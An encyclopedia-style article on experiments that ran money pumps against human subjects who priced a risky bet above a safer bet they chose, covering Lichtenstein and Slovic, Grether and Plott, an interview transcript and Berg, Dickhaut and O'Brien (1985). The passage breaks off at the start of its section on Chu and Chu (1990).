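# Experiments that tried to money-pump preference reversals in human subjects

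## What a preference reversal is and how it could be exploited

A preference reversal occurs when a person chooses the safer of two bets but puts a higher price on the riskier one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported the pattern in 1971. It particularly troubled economists because, under standard economic theory, choices and prices reflect the same underlying preference, so people should choose the bet they price higher.

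The disagreement between people's choices and their prices also lets others take money from them. A trader who buys and sells bets at a person's own prices, and swaps them according to that person's own choices, can lead him through a cycle of trades that ends where it began, except that he has less money. Decision theorists call this cycle a money pump and have long used it to argue that preferences ought to be consistent. Most money pumps are hypothetical, but Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien (1985) and Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) ran them on real subjects for real money and recorded whether the subjects kept reversing. Experimental economists call the procedure arbitrage.

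### The two bets and the two tasks

The experiments work with pairs of bets. A P-bet gives a high chance of winning a modest sum, and a $-bet gives a low chance of winning a larger one. One pair turns up again and again:

- P-bet: 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and 1 chance in 36 of losing $1.
- $-bet: 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, and 25 chances in 36 of losing $1.50.

The average payoff of the P-bet is (35 × $4 − 1 × $1) / 36, or about $3.86. For the $-bet it is (11 × $16 − 25 × $1.50) / 36, or about $3.85. Someone who cared only about averages would be nearly indifferent between them. The P-bet is close to a sure $4, while the $-bet loses more than two-thirds of the time.

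In the choice task, a subject sees both bets and says which he would rather play. In the pricing task, he sees one bet at a time and names the amount of money it is worth to him, usually the lowest amount he would sell it for. This is his stated price.

A seller normally asks for more than his true minimum in the hope of pushing the buyer up. Experimenters remove this incentive with a method here called the random-price selling procedure, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964) introduced in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*. The subject owns the bet and names his minimum price. The experimenter then draws an offer at random, often between $0 and $9.99. If the offer is at least as high as the subject's price, he sells the bet and receives the offer, not the price he named. Otherwise, he keeps the bet and plays it.

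A subject who values the $-bet at exactly $3.80 does best to name that price, because his price affects whether he sells but not how much he receives if he does. If he names $5.50 and the offer is $5, he keeps a bet worth $3.80 to him when he could have had $5. If he names $3 and the offer is $3.20, he sells the bet for 60 cents less than it is worth to him.

This argument has a gap because it relies on the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which holds that a preference between two gambles does not depend on the parts they have in common. *Preference Reversal*, a literature review by Braga (2003), retells Karni and Safra's 1987 example of a person who ranks everything consistently but violates independence. The classic P-bet is worth $3.065 to him and the classic $-bet $3.038, yet he does best in the procedure by naming $3.43 for the P-bet and $4.33 for the $-bet. He would look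 like someone whose preferences reverse, even though his ranking of the two bets is consistent.

The loophole is real, but it probably explains little of subjects' behavior. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman dropped the procedure in a 1990 experiment, which Braga also reviews. Instead, a random device decided whether a subject would play the bet he had chosen or the bet he had priced higher. Most of the stakes were imaginary, but a control group with a 15% chance of real payment behaved the same way. Subjects still chose the P-bet but priced the $-bet higher in 45% of all responses, and did the opposite in 4%.

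In a standard reversal, a person chooses the P-bet but states a higher price for the $-bet. In a non-standard reversal, a person chooses the $-bet but states a higher price for the P-bet. Either one is hard to reconcile with a single ranking of the bets. If a man would be exactly as happy with $5.50 as with the $-bet, and exactly as happy with $3.50 as with the P-bet, he should choose the $-bet over the P-bet, because he would rather have $5.50 than $3.50.

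### The original experiments

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted the standard reversal. In earlier work they had noticed that people's prices followed the amount to win, while their choices followed the probabilities. They built pairs of bets in which they expected prices and choices to favor different bets, and ran three experiments. The percentages below are shares of all choices.

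| Experiment | Subjects analysed | Stated price | Stakes | Standard reversals | Non-standard reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 173 | lowest selling price | imaginary | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| II | 66 | highest buying price | imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| III | 14 | lowest selling price, random-price procedure | real | 32.1% | 4.8% |

In Experiment I the subjects chose from each pair, did about an hour of other work, and then priced the bets one by one. Of the 173 subjects, 127 reversed every time they had chosen the P-bet. The subjects had also rated how strongly they preferred each chosen bet on a four-point scale. The ratings were as high for the choices they later contradicted as for the others, so indifference does not explain the reversals.

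Experiment III was the smallest and most carefully run. Each subject worked alone with the experimenter, who went through every choice and price with him three times, reminded him of his earlier answers, and urged him to change any that did not reflect his real feelings. Only the final answers counted. A roulette wheel settled the bets, and subjects left with between 80 cents and $8. Six of the fourteen subjects still reversed every time they had chosen the P-bet, and five more reversed some of the time.

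Preference reversals might be careless mistakes. Suppose each person has one true ranking of the two bets but sometimes reports the opposite by mistake, with probability r when choosing and s when pricing. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the P-bet. Standard reversals should then occur with probability p(1−r)s + (1−p)r(1−s), and non-standard reversals with probability pr(1−s) + (1−p)(1−r)s. When p is one half, the two expressions are equal, so mistakes alone should make both kinds of reversal equally common.

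Lichtenstein and Slovic solved the random-error model for p and found that no possible value fitted any of the three experiments. They then tried the nearest admissible value, one half, and rejected it too because standard reversals far outnumbered non-standard ones. Braga fairly objects that this last step tested only one value of p, not the model in general. Still, random errors seem unlikely to explain a rate of 42.5% for standard reversals against 3.1% for non-standard ones.

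Lichtenstein and Slovic next ran the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where 44 players gambled with their own money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports that players who chose the P-bet of a favourable pair later priced the $-bet higher in 185 of 229 cases (81%). Players who chose the $-bet priced the P-bet higher in 25 of 255 cases (10%).

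### The economists' attempt to get rid of it

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott did not believe the result would survive proper economic controls. The abstract of their 1979 paper, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, describes their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They objected that most earlier subjects had gambled for imaginary stakes, and that those in Experiment III had played for points without learning until the end how the points converted into money. Subjects who play out one bet after another also grow richer or poorer as they go, which might change their appetite for risk. The figures given here for Grether and Plott's experiments come from Braga's review.

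So Grether and Plott used the same pairs of bets and split their subjects into two groups. One received a flat $7. The other played for real money, and the experimenters carried out only one decision, drawn at the end, to keep subjects' wealth steady. When subjects chose the P-bet, they reversed their preference 56% of the time with flat pay and 70% with real stakes. Grether and Plott concluded that the phenomenon had been replicated and "is even stronger".

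In a second experiment, they stopped using the word "sell", in case it made subjects bargain instinctively, and instead asked for the exact dollar amount that would leave the subject indifferent between the money and the bet. The reversal rate hardly changed.

Whether real money made the effect stronger depends on what one divides by. Braga recomputed the rates in three ways, leaving out ties, which is why his percentages run a little above the published ones:

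| Reversals as a share of | Standard, flat pay | Standard, real stakes | Non-standard, flat pay | Non-standard, real stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| choices of the same bet | 59.2% | 72.6% | 11.2% | 13.1% |
| all choices | 29.0% | 26.4% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| cases where the other bet had the higher price | 39.0% | 32.2% | 22.2% | 45.8% |

Among subjects playing for real money, standard reversals were 13 points higher as a share of P-bet choices but slightly lower as a share of all choices. These subjects chose the P-bet less often (36.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the others), so slightly fewer standard reversals made up a larger share of a much smaller number of P-bet choices.

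The natural measure for money pumps is the share of all choices that are reversals in either direction, since a trader can profit from both. By this measure, reversals were about as common with flat pay (34.7% of decisions) as with real stakes (34.8%). The imbalance between standard and non-standard reversals matters more for judging whether people have a systematic bias, because carelessness alone would also produce reversals, and a trader could exploit those just as well. A fall in the total can therefore mean a weaker bias or only fewer careless mistakes.

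The same difficulty arises in judging whether practice helps. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel, sceptics who followed up on Grether and Plott in 1982, had their subjects do all the tasks twice. In one group, standard reversals fell from 54.2% to 47.5% of P-bet choices, and they reported no significant effect of experience. As a share of all choices, reversals fell from 32.5% to 18.2%, which looks like a much larger drop. By the second round subjects mostly chose the $-bet, which left fewer P-bet choices to contradict. Nobody had traded against these subjects, so repetition alone can lower the count of reversals.

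### How the pump works

Suppose a subject chooses the P-bet over the $-bet but states a price of $5.50 for the $-bet and $3.50 for the P-bet. He starts with some cash and no bet.

1. The experimenter sells him the $-bet for $5.50. He said it was worth that much.
2. The experimenter offers to swap the $-bet for the P-bet. He said he would rather play the P-bet, so he accepts.
3. The experimenter buys the P-bet back for $3.50. He said he would part with it for that.

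He again holds no bet, and he is $2 poorer. Nobody has spun a wheel, so his loss did not depend on chance, and the experimenter can start over at once. A footnote in Lichtenstein and Slovic describes this game, played for points. The experimenter's profit on each round is the gap between the two stated prices, so a subject who reverses by 10 cents is a much less profitable target than one who reverses by $4.

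To exploit a non-standard reversal, the experimenter makes the same cycle of trades in the opposite direction. Suppose the subject chooses the $-bet but prices the P-bet at $4 and the $-bet at $3. The experimenter sells him the P-bet for $4, swaps it for the $-bet, which he prefers, and buys the $-bet back for $3, so the subject loses $1.

The pump fails on a subject whose choices and prices agree. Suppose he chooses the P-bet over the $-bet and prices them at $5.50 and $3.50. If the experimenter sells him the $-bet for $3.50, swaps it for the P-bet, and buys that back for $5.50, the experimenter loses $2. The reverse cycle would require the subject to give up the P-bet for the $-bet, which he refuses to do. In these experiments, coherence means this agreement between choices and stated prices. A coherent subject may like any amount of risk and may name prices that most people would find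 absurd.

### A selling price used as a buying price

Step 1 of the circle assumes that the subject would buy the $-bet for $5.50, but he named that sum as the lowest price at which he would sell it. People often ask considerably more to give up a bet than they would pay to get it. Suppose this subject would pay at most $3 for the $-bet. He then refuses the trade in step 1. If the experimenter lowers the price to $3, the subject pays it, swaps the $-bet for the P-bet, and sells the P-bet for $3.50, so the experimenter loses 50 cents. The pump works only if the most a subject would pay for the $-bet exceeds the least he would take for the P-bet, and an ordinary reversal experiment does not measure the most he would pay.

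Lichtenstein and Slovic's data suggest that the gap between selling and buying prices is large. In Experiment I, where subjects named selling prices, the average price for a $-bet was $3.56 above its average payoff. In Experiment II, where subjects named buying prices, it was a few cents below. The two experiments used different bets and different people, so $3.56 is only a rough measure of the gap. But standard reversals were also much rarer with buying prices (27.1% against 42.5%), so a trader who had to sell to people first probably couldn't exploit some of those who reverse as sellers.

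Asking for buying prices throughout does not fix the pump. It makes step 1 legitimate, but in step 3 the experimenter now buys the P-bet at a price the subject gave as a buyer, and the subject may demand more to sell it. Lichtenstein and Slovic add that a reversal between choices and buying prices need not violate utility theory, because paying for a bet lowers every outcome by the amount paid, and a person may feel differently about the bets as a result.

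The gap between buying and selling prices does not make the subject consistent, however. Give him the $-bet for nothing and start at step 2. He swaps it for the P-bet and sells that for $3.50. He has now let the $-bet go for $3.50 after saying he would not take less than $5.50, and he never had to buy anything. What the gap can block is the return to the starting point, and with it the chance to take his money over and over. (Even this shortened version supposes that he will hand over a bet he already owns as readily as he chose between two he did not own.)

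To complete the cycle of trades, an experimenter needs a single price at which the subject is bound both to buy and to sell. This conflicts with the random-price selling procedure, in which the experimenter tells the subject to state his minimum selling price. Braga points out that a rational subject who knew he might also have to buy at that price might have to ignore the instruction.

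## An interview in which one student was talked through a money pump

Lichtenstein and Slovic tried the money pump on some of their own subjects, but only in conversation. After Experiment III, in which fourteen male students played for real stakes, they interviewed the eleven who had made standard reversals and tried to persuade them to change their answers. The interviewer began by explaining the inconsistency. If the student did not change his answers, the interviewer told him that people could call them irrational. If that also failed, the interviewer explained the money pump and urged him again to change. Six of the eleven changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the pump, and two refused to change anything.

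Sarah Lichtenstein held one such interview with a male college student, and part of it has been transcribed. The interview took place in May 1968 and lasted half an hour, according to *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein*, a web page by Slovic's research institute, Decision Research, that also offers an audio excerpt. Lichtenstein and Slovic first published the transcript in 2006, as an appendix to the third chapter of *The Construction of Preference*, a book they edited. It may be the transcript they offered in 1971 to send to readers on request. The bets and the three rounds of answers match Experiment III, so the student was almost certainly one of the eleven.

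### His answers and his reasons for them

The interview concerned the classic pair of bets, with the stakes in points. Bet A is the $-bet and Bet B is the P-bet.

| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 11/36 to win 1,600 points | 35/36 to win 400 points |
| Chance of losing | 25/36 to lose 150 points | 1/36 to lose 100 points |
| Average payoff | 385 points | 386 points |
| His stated prices, rounds 1 to 3 | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |
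| Times he chose it | 0 | 3 |

He had practiced by this point, since subjects in Experiment III went through as many as twelve practice trials of the random-price selling procedure before they priced these bets. The experimenter also showed them how to check a price by asking themselves whether they would rather play the bet or have that sum, and adjusting the price until they had no preference.

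When Lichtenstein asked whether he would change either price, the student said he certainly wouldn't change the one for Bet B. He defended the 550 for Bet A by saying that he had about a one-third chance of winning, and a third of 1,600 is 533. He said he might move it by 25 or 50 points, but not drastically. He had rounded the chance of winning up slightly and left out the 150 points he would lose more than two-thirds of the time. The bet's average payoff, including losses, is 385. Lichtenstein and Slovic noticed that some other subjects also multiplied the prize by the chance of winning and ignored the possible loss.

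He gave a different kind of reason for choosing Bet B, which was that he was less likely to lose. His chance of losing was very small with Bet B and two in three with Bet A. He didn't mention the size of the prize, on which he had based his price for Bet A.

Other students interviewed gave similar accounts. One, whom Lichtenstein and Slovic call L. H., said he had looked at the odds when choosing but at the points when pricing. Another, M. K., said his assessment of the $-bet changed when he saw it alone, because he was no longer comparing it with anything. A third, L. F., said he judged bets by two different models, admitted that neither was quite accurate, and said he would keep both.

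The student's price of 400 points for Bet B is also strange. Bet B never pays more than 400 and occasionally loses 100, so anyone who prefers more points to fewer should prefer a certain 400. The student explained that he had bid as high as he could and would have bid more if the prize had allowed it. He seems to have wanted the price to show how much he liked the bet, which a selling price can't sensibly do once it reaches the top prize.

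### The trades

Lichtenstein pointed out that the student had put a higher price on the bet he didn't want to play. He found this "kind of strange" and conceded that his reasoning might not be very good, but he had "no qualms" about it. She called the pattern irrational and contradictory. He replied that perhaps he just liked to go with the sure thing. She suggested that he might lower his price for Bet A below 400, which would bring his prices into line with his choice. He said this wouldn't be right, because the bet wasn't worth less. She then proposed what she called a money pump game.

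1. If he thought Bet A was worth 550 points, she said, he ought to be willing to give her 550 points for it. He agreed that this was reasonable. He now had Bet A, and she had his 550 points.
2. She asked whether he wouldn't rather have Bet B. He said yes, since it was a sure thing, and they swapped.
3. She offered to buy Bet B for 401 points, one more than the price he had put on it. "Well certainly," he said.

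She had taken 550 points and paid out 401, so she was 149 points ahead and had both bets back.

The student said "I'm losing money" straight after the swap, before the interviewer had made her offer for Bet B. He was right, because he had paid 550 points for a position that could now return at most 400, and he would lose at least 150 if he played the bet. When she went over the totals at the end, he said he had noticed "immediately", joked about his good reasoning, and asked how many times they would go through this. She answered that she could go on indefinitely as long as he stuck to his answers.

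The student's 149-point loss came entirely from the price he paid for Bet A. He bought it for 550 points, though its average payoff was about 385, and so lost about 165. The swap gained him about one point, and the sale gained him about 15, because he received 401 points for a bet worth 386 on average. Anyone should accept that sale, since the bet paid 400 points at best. He would also have lost points at the other prices he stated for Bet A: 99 a round at 500, and 249 at 650.

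He had the least reason to accept the first trade, because he had named 550 as a selling price, not as a sum he would pay. He hesitated briefly before agreeing. Lichtenstein had asked him whether the trade sounded reasonable, and it is easier to say yes to that than to actually pay. If he had been willing to pay only the average payoff of 385, the same cycle would have left him 16 points richer.

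### Which answer to give up

After the game, the student agreed that his pattern of answers "ain't so good" and said he might change something, but he did not know what and wanted more time to think.

He could have made his answers agree by lowering his price for Bet A below his price for Bet B, choosing Bet A instead of Bet B, or raising his price for Bet B above 550 points. The last would have been absurd, because Bet B's top prize was 400 points. Over the next few minutes he considered the other two but did neither.

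He thought he would look at the 550 first. Lichtenstein told him that if he changed nothing else, he would have to lower it to 399 or less. Earlier he had been prepared to lower it by 25 or 50 points, which would still have let her take between 99 and 124 points from him on each round. He answered that he would be making the change "just to make myself look rational". A price of 399 would mean that he was willing to sell Bet A for 399 points, and he wasn't. The experimenters had taught their subjects to check prices this way, and he applied the check correctly. He understood what a selling price was and still would not accept one that agreed with his choice.

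Then he wondered whether he should change his choice to Bet A. Lichtenstein asked whether he could honestly be happier playing Bet A. He said no, he would be happier playing Bet B, because with it he was "a sure winner". She told him that she had pushed him as far as she knew how without actually insulting him, and he agreed. The transcript ends there, with all his answers the same as at the start.

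The student saw the loss almost at once but could not say which of his answers was wrong. To see the loss, he only had to notice that 550 is more than 400, without comparing the two bets. To correct his answers, he needed a ranking of the bets that he trusted more than his prices or his choices, and he showed no sign of having one. Each time he checked an answer against his feelings, they supported it. Slovic and others later argued that people often construct their preferences while answering, which would explain why he had no existing preference to consult.

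Lichtenstein might have helped the student by offering him a choice between Bet A and, say, 401 points for certain. Instead she asked whether 399 was a fair price for Bet A, which kept him thinking about prices. He liked the sure thing so much that he might well have taken the points, and that would have given him his own reason to lower the 550. Later evidence makes this plausible. Slovic's 1995 article *The Construction of Preference*, which has the same title as a later book, reviews an experiment he ran with Tversky and Kahneman. Nearly two-thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the $-bet, meaning that subjects would have taken their own stated price over the bet if offered the choice. If the student was like most of those subjects, his choice of Bet B was steadier than his price for Bet A, and he was defending that price when he would have accepted less.

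### How much one interview can support

Lichtenstein told the student that she was pushing him "very hard", and she often phrased her points as questions that invited a yes, such as whether it wasn't reasonable for her to take his 550 points. He also had no points to lose in the game and no reason to spoil her demonstration, so his agreement to the trades is weak evidence that he would have made them with his own money.

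The same pressure makes his refusal to change more informative. Everything she said pushed him toward lowering the 550 or switching his choice, and giving way would have ended the questioning. He had also already conceded that the pattern was faulty. Politeness is therefore a less likely explanation for his final answers than for those of the students who did change. Still, he may have been stubborn. Before the game he told her that she probably couldn't persuade him but could try. He seemed to enjoy the argument, and after saying that, he may not have wanted to back down half an hour later.

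He was also unusual among the eleven students, nine of whom changed something. Five held out through the milder persuasion, and three of those gave way after the interviewer explained the money pump. By the end he resembles the two who refused, although Lichtenstein and Slovic say that those two insisted throughout that their answers reflected their true feelings, and this student wavered. The money pump persuaded most of the students who had held out until then, which a reader of the transcript alone would not expect, though five students is a tiny sample.

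It is less clear what the nine had been persuaded of. Lichtenstein and Slovic count students who changed one or more answers, and each student had faced six pairs of bets, so one who changed a single price could have kept other reversals. No one brought the students back to see whether they would give the revised answers again. A student could lower a price because he now thought the bet was worth less, or because an experimenter had shown him that she was looking for 399. The student in the transcript clearly saw that he could lower his price for the second reason, and he declined to.

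Slovic's article describes these results more strongly than the 1971 paper does. He writes that the paper showed subjects who persisted in reversing could be turned into money pumps, "continuously giving money to the experimenters". In the 1971 paper, the interviewer only explained the game to these subjects. The student in the transcript talked through one round and noticed his loss before it ended. If the points had been his own, he could have refused to buy Bet A a second time without changing any of his opinions about the two bets.

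## Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985): trading against subjects who reversed

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, took real money from subjects who reversed and then gave them the same decisions again. The student in Lichtenstein's interview had lost points that he didn't own.

Earlier experiments had already found reversals when subjects played for real stakes. But in an experiment like Grether and Plott's, a reversal costs the subject almost nothing, and he has no way to notice the loss. A money pump makes reversals cost more and lets the subject see what he has lost.

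### What a reversal costs

Suppose again that a subject chooses the P-bet over the $-bet, but prices the P-bet at $3.50 and the $-bet at $5.50. Suppose also that his choice and his price for the P-bet are right, and only his price for the $-bet is wrong. The $-bet is then worth at most $3.50 to him. Assume for now that it is worth exactly $3.50.

Under the random-price selling procedure, a subject who asks $5.50 for a bet worth $3.50 to him loses only if the offer falls between those two amounts. He rightly keeps the bet at lower offers and sells it at higher ones. If offers are spread evenly from $0 to $9.99, about one in five falls in that range, and he then keeps a bet worth $3.50 when he could have had $4.50 on average. His expected loss is therefore about 20 cents, or about 1 cent if the experimenter carries out only one of eighteen decisions, as Grether and Plott did. By comparison,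 one round of a money pump costs him $2.

If the two prices are g dollars apart, a subject loses g dollars to the pump. The expected loss under the selling procedure is about g²/20 dollars, because a wider gap makes a harmful offer both more likely and more costly.

| Gap between the two prices | Expected loss, selling procedure | The same, if one decision in 18 counts | Loss from one round of the pump |
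|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 1.25 cents | 0.07 cents | 50 cents |
| $2 | 20 cents | 1.1 cents | $2 |
| $4 | 80 cents | 4.4 cents | $4 |

The subject can't see the loss under the selling procedure either. If the offer is $4.50, he keeps the bet, which he has just priced at $5.50. He gets no sign afterward that he made a mistake, and he might win the $16.

The economist Glenn Harrison criticized the whole preference-reversal literature in 1994, arguing that subjects had hardly any reason to make the effort of answering carefully. Braga reports that Harrison calculated that inconsistency cost subjects an average of 0.64 cents per decision in Robert Reilly's 1982 experiment, and 0.6 cents in Harrison's own replication of Grether and Plott. Even when the experimenter carried out a decision, the cost was only about 12 cents, on bets with average payoffs between $1.67 and $3.85.

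Braga replies that nobody can observe this cost, because calculating it requires knowing what the $-bet is truly worth to the subject, and the experiment records only his stated price. Harrison assumed, as the example above does, that choices and P-bet prices are correct. Those assumptions imply that the $-bet is worth less than the subject's price for the P-bet, but not how much less. Braga suspects that Harrison used the P-bet's price as the $-bet's true value, which gives the smallest possible loss. If the $-bet in the example is really worth $1.50, the subject has overpriced it by $4, and his expected loss is 80 cents, four times as much. Harrison also counted no loss when a subject's choices and prices agreed, although someone who overprices both bets loses money too.

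The estimate also depends on which of the subject's answers is wrong. If the $-bet is worth $5.50 to him, he erred in choosing the P-bet. That costs him the whole $2 if the experimenter carries out the choice, or about 11 cents on average if the experimenter carries out only one decision in eighteen.

Harrison's figure is probably too low, perhaps by several times. But even four times 1 cent is only 4 cents, while the pump would take $2 for the same pair of prices. Braga's reply weakens the estimate, but the ordinary experiment is still a poor test of whether people learn from losses.

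Braga's second point, which matters more for the pump, is that subjects may not notice the cost of a mistake at all, in which case making it somewhat larger won't help. One of Harrison's own experiments supports him. Harrison doubled the expected cost of any given mistake by cutting the range of offers to between $0 and $4.99, and subjects reversed about as often as before. Braga suggests experimenters play out each decision immediately so that subjects can see the result. A pump does something similar, since the subject watches the experimenter take his money.

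### The design

The design and results given here come from Braga's review. Each subject completed two identical runs of eighteen tasks, choosing one bet from each of six pairs and pricing all twelve bets in each run.

In the sessions without arbitrage, the experimenters then drew one of the eighteen decisions at random and carried it out for real money, as Grether and Plott had done. The second run followed. The arbitrage sessions added two things to this plan. The experimenters told subjects that the experimenters could make any transactions with them that were consistent with the subjects' decisions, but did not mention a money pump. Between the last task and the random draw, the experimenters traded against every reversal the subject had made.

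The experimenters took the subject through the cycle of trades once for each pair on which he had reversed, and deducted his losses from his starting $7. The second run ended the same way.

Unlike the student in the interview, these subjects could not refuse a trade. They had agreed in advance to be bound by their answers, so they could protect themselves only by answering differently next time. The study therefore measures how people respond after a money pump has cost them money, not whether they would enter one voluntarily.

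The trades also came only after all eighteen answers, so a subject who reversed on the first pair could not learn from it before reaching the second. This had the advantage of keeping his wealth constant while he answered. But the losses at the end of the second run came too late to affect anything the experimenters measured, so the whole result depends on how subjects responded to one batch of losses. Chu and Chu (1990), by contrast, kept trading on the same pair until the subject's answers agreed.

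Berg and colleagues also addressed the problem that a subject who names a minimum selling price has not agreed to buy at it. Half of their treatments used the random-price selling procedure, where this problem arises, and the other half used a pricing procedure that gave subjects no conflicting instructions. Braga says that the results were basically the same under both, and he pools them. This suggests that the reversals the experimenters traded on did not come mainly from subjects pricing as sellers and then having to pay as buyers.

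Braga does not report the number of subjects or how much they varied, so there is no indication of how easily chance could have produced the differences between the averages below.

### Before and after the losses

The first four rows of the table are Braga's figures. The last two are the number of reversals times the average gap, which is roughly the amount that one round of trades per reversal took from the average subject, or could have taken in the sessions without arbitrage.

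| | First run | Second run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals per subject, no arbitrage | 1.89 | 1.68 | −11% |
| Reversals per subject, arbitrage | 2.42 | 1.60 | −34% |
| Average gap in price, no arbitrage | $4.79 | $3.41 | −29% |
| Average gap in price, arbitrage | $3.27 | $1.77 | −46% |
| Number × gap, no arbitrage | $9.05 | $5.73 | −37% |
| Number × gap, arbitrage | $7.91 | $2.83 | −64% |

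Subjects in the arbitrage sessions reversed on 40% of the six pairs in the first run and on 27% in the second. The average subject lost about $7.90 in the trades after the first run, more than the $7 he started with, and about another $2.80 after the second. (These sums are exact only if Braga's average gap gives every reversal equal weight.) By the calculation earlier in this section, the same first-run reversals would have cost a subject about 7 cents in an ordinary experiment.

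In the first run without arbitrage, the two prices in a reversal differed by $4.79 on average, a surprisingly large gap for bets with average payoffs of between $1 and $4. Many subjects who reversed must have priced the $-bet far above its average payoff.

A common summary of the study is that arbitrage reduced the size of reversals more than their number. This is true within the arbitrage sessions, where the size fell by 46% and the number by 34%. It also looks true when the second runs with and without arbitrage are compared. Subjects reversed about as often with arbitrage as without it (1.60 times against 1.68), but by only about half as much ($1.77 against $3.41).

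However, subjects whom nobody had traded against also narrowed their gaps, by 29%, while reversing almost as often as before, so practice alone seems to reduce the size of reversals. If the subjects in the arbitrage sessions had improved only as much as the others, they would have made 2.15 reversals in the second run, with an average gap of $2.33. They actually made 1.60, with an average gap of $1.77. On this comparison, losing money reduced both the number and the size of reversals by about a quarter.

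The comparison of second runs gives a different answer because the two groups already differed in the first run, before anyone had lost money. In that run, the gap was $1.52 smaller in the arbitrage sessions. Knowing that the experimenters might hold them to their prices could have made subjects more careful. That would be an effect of arbitrage in a broad sense, but it would come from the warning, and the question here is how the losses affected subjects.

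The warning doesn't explain the first run very well, either. Subjects who had been warned named prices that were closer together, as if they feared having to pay them, but they also reversed more often than the others. Braga guesses that some subjects priced the $-bets low because they were afraid of having to buy them, then chose them anyway. This would explain both results, because it produces non-standard reversals, which are usually small. A subject who prices the P-bet at $3.50 can't make a non-standard reversal of more than $3.50 unless he puts a negative price on the $-bet, whereas a standard reversal can be much larger. Braga adds that the published data aren't sufficient to test this.

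The arbitrage sessions may also have happened to include more people who reverse, or people who reversed more than usual that day. If chance accounts for some of the 2.42 reversals per subject in the first run of those sessions, the average would have fallen in the second run without any trades, and the 34% fall overstates the effect of the losses. The groups differed by 0.53 reversals per subject in the first run, nearly as much as the 0.61 by which the fall with arbitrage exceeded the fall without it.

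### What the total hides

Berg and colleagues focus on the sum of all inconsistencies, which matters to a trader, but a fall in that sum could come from either a weaker bias or fewer careless mistakes.

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien separate the two kinds of reversal only for the treatment that used the selling procedure without arbitrage. In the first run, subjects in that treatment put the higher price on the $-bet after 51% of their P-bet choices (standard reversals) and on the P-bet after 24% of their $-bet choices (non-standard reversals). In the second run the figures were 58% and 16%. Non-standard reversals became rarer with practice and standard reversals became, if anything, more common among P-bet choices, as one would expect if practice removes slips but not the bias.

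The same could have happened in the arbitrage sessions. If the 2.42 reversals in the first run were 1.5 standard and 0.92 non-standard, and the 1.60 in the second were 1.5 and 0.1, subjects would have become harder to exploit while still showing the pattern that Lichtenstein and Slovic discovered. If the 1.60 were instead 0.8 of each, the bias would have disappeared and only mistakes would remain. The published total is consistent with either split.

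### How later authors have read the result

According to Braga, the study's main, "if unsurprising", conclusion is that subjects become less inconsistent after a money pump has exploited them. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) list the same experiment among those in which reversals were still observed. Both readings are accurate, because losses reduced reversals but more than a quarter of the decisions afterwards were still reversals. Some later authors cite the 1985 study together with Chu and Chu's as evidence that reversals persist even when the experimenter exploits them. This fits the 1985 results but not Chu and Chu's, where the reversals disappeared.

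Berg and Dickhaut later collected evidence from other experiments with which the 27% can be compared. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010), in *Preference Reversals*, re-examined existing experiments according to whether subjects' pay gave them a reason to reveal their true preferences. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2013) summarises the figures. Reversal rates ranged from 22% to 54% of all decisions. The pooled rate was 41% when pay gave subjects no such reason (4,644 decisions) and 36% when it did (3,185 decisions), a difference the paper describes as only marginally significant.

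By this standard, the subjects in the arbitrage sessions ended with a low but not extraordinary reversal rate. They began at 40%, somewhat above the average for paid subjects, while the group without arbitrage began at 32%, somewhat below it. This adds to the suspicion that part of the contrast between the groups came from their different starting rates.

The reanalysis found a clearer effect of pay on the pattern of answers than on the number of reversals. Without pay that rewarded truthful answers, subjects favored the P-bet in 52% of their choices but in only 32% of their prices. With it, the figures were 41% and 28%, so the two tasks agreed more closely. The reanalysis concludes that stable preferences with random errors can explain the answers of paid subjects, though not those of unpaid ones. It stresses that this shows only in the entire pattern of responses, because the reversal rate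 barely moves. By that standard, the 1985 study's total for the arbitrage sessions is insufficient.

They also found a way to reduce reversals without trading. In one of their experiments, first published in 2003, subjects played for points that determined their chance of winning a prize, on a scale that rewarded avoiding risk. This gave them a good reason to prefer the P-bet, and they chose it 93% of the time. Only 16% of their 275 decisions were reversals. The bets and subjects differed from those of 1985, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many reversals occur because people are nearly indifferent between the two bets. A pump can make such people wary of contradicting themselves without giving them a reason to prefer either bet.

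The 2013 experiments also cast doubt on the claim that the *losses* made subjects more consistent. Berg and colleagues paid everyone a flat fee. Some subjects only stated their preferences, while others saw the experimenter play out their decisions for points that were worth nothing. Subjects favored the P-bet more often in choices than in prices, by 28 percentage points when nothing was played out and by 11 when they saw the outcomes. The overall reversal rate hardly changed (41% against 39%), but seeing the outcomes brought choices and prices closer together with no money at stake.

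Besides losing money, subjects in the 1985 arbitrage sessions got a vivid demonstration that their answers conflicted, because the experimenters turned each reversal into three trades at the subjects' own prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic had changed most of their students' minds by conversation alone. To separate the effect of the demonstration from the effect of the loss, the 1985 experiment would have needed a third group, in which the experimenters made the same trades and then returned the money.

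## Chu and Chu (1990): how quickly subjects stopped losing money

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) traded against each subject after every pair of bets, then repeated the same pair until his choice and prices agreed. This let them count how many losses he took before he stopped losing money. The 1985 experimenters had traded only after all the answers were in, and then had their subjects start again.

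The design and counts given here come from Braga's review. He describes one experiment, with 83 subjects and three pairs of bets, and does not say who the subjects were.

### One pair at a time

Each subject went through the pairs individually, in these steps:

1. The experimenter showed him a pair of bets. He said which bet he preferred and named a "fair" price for each.
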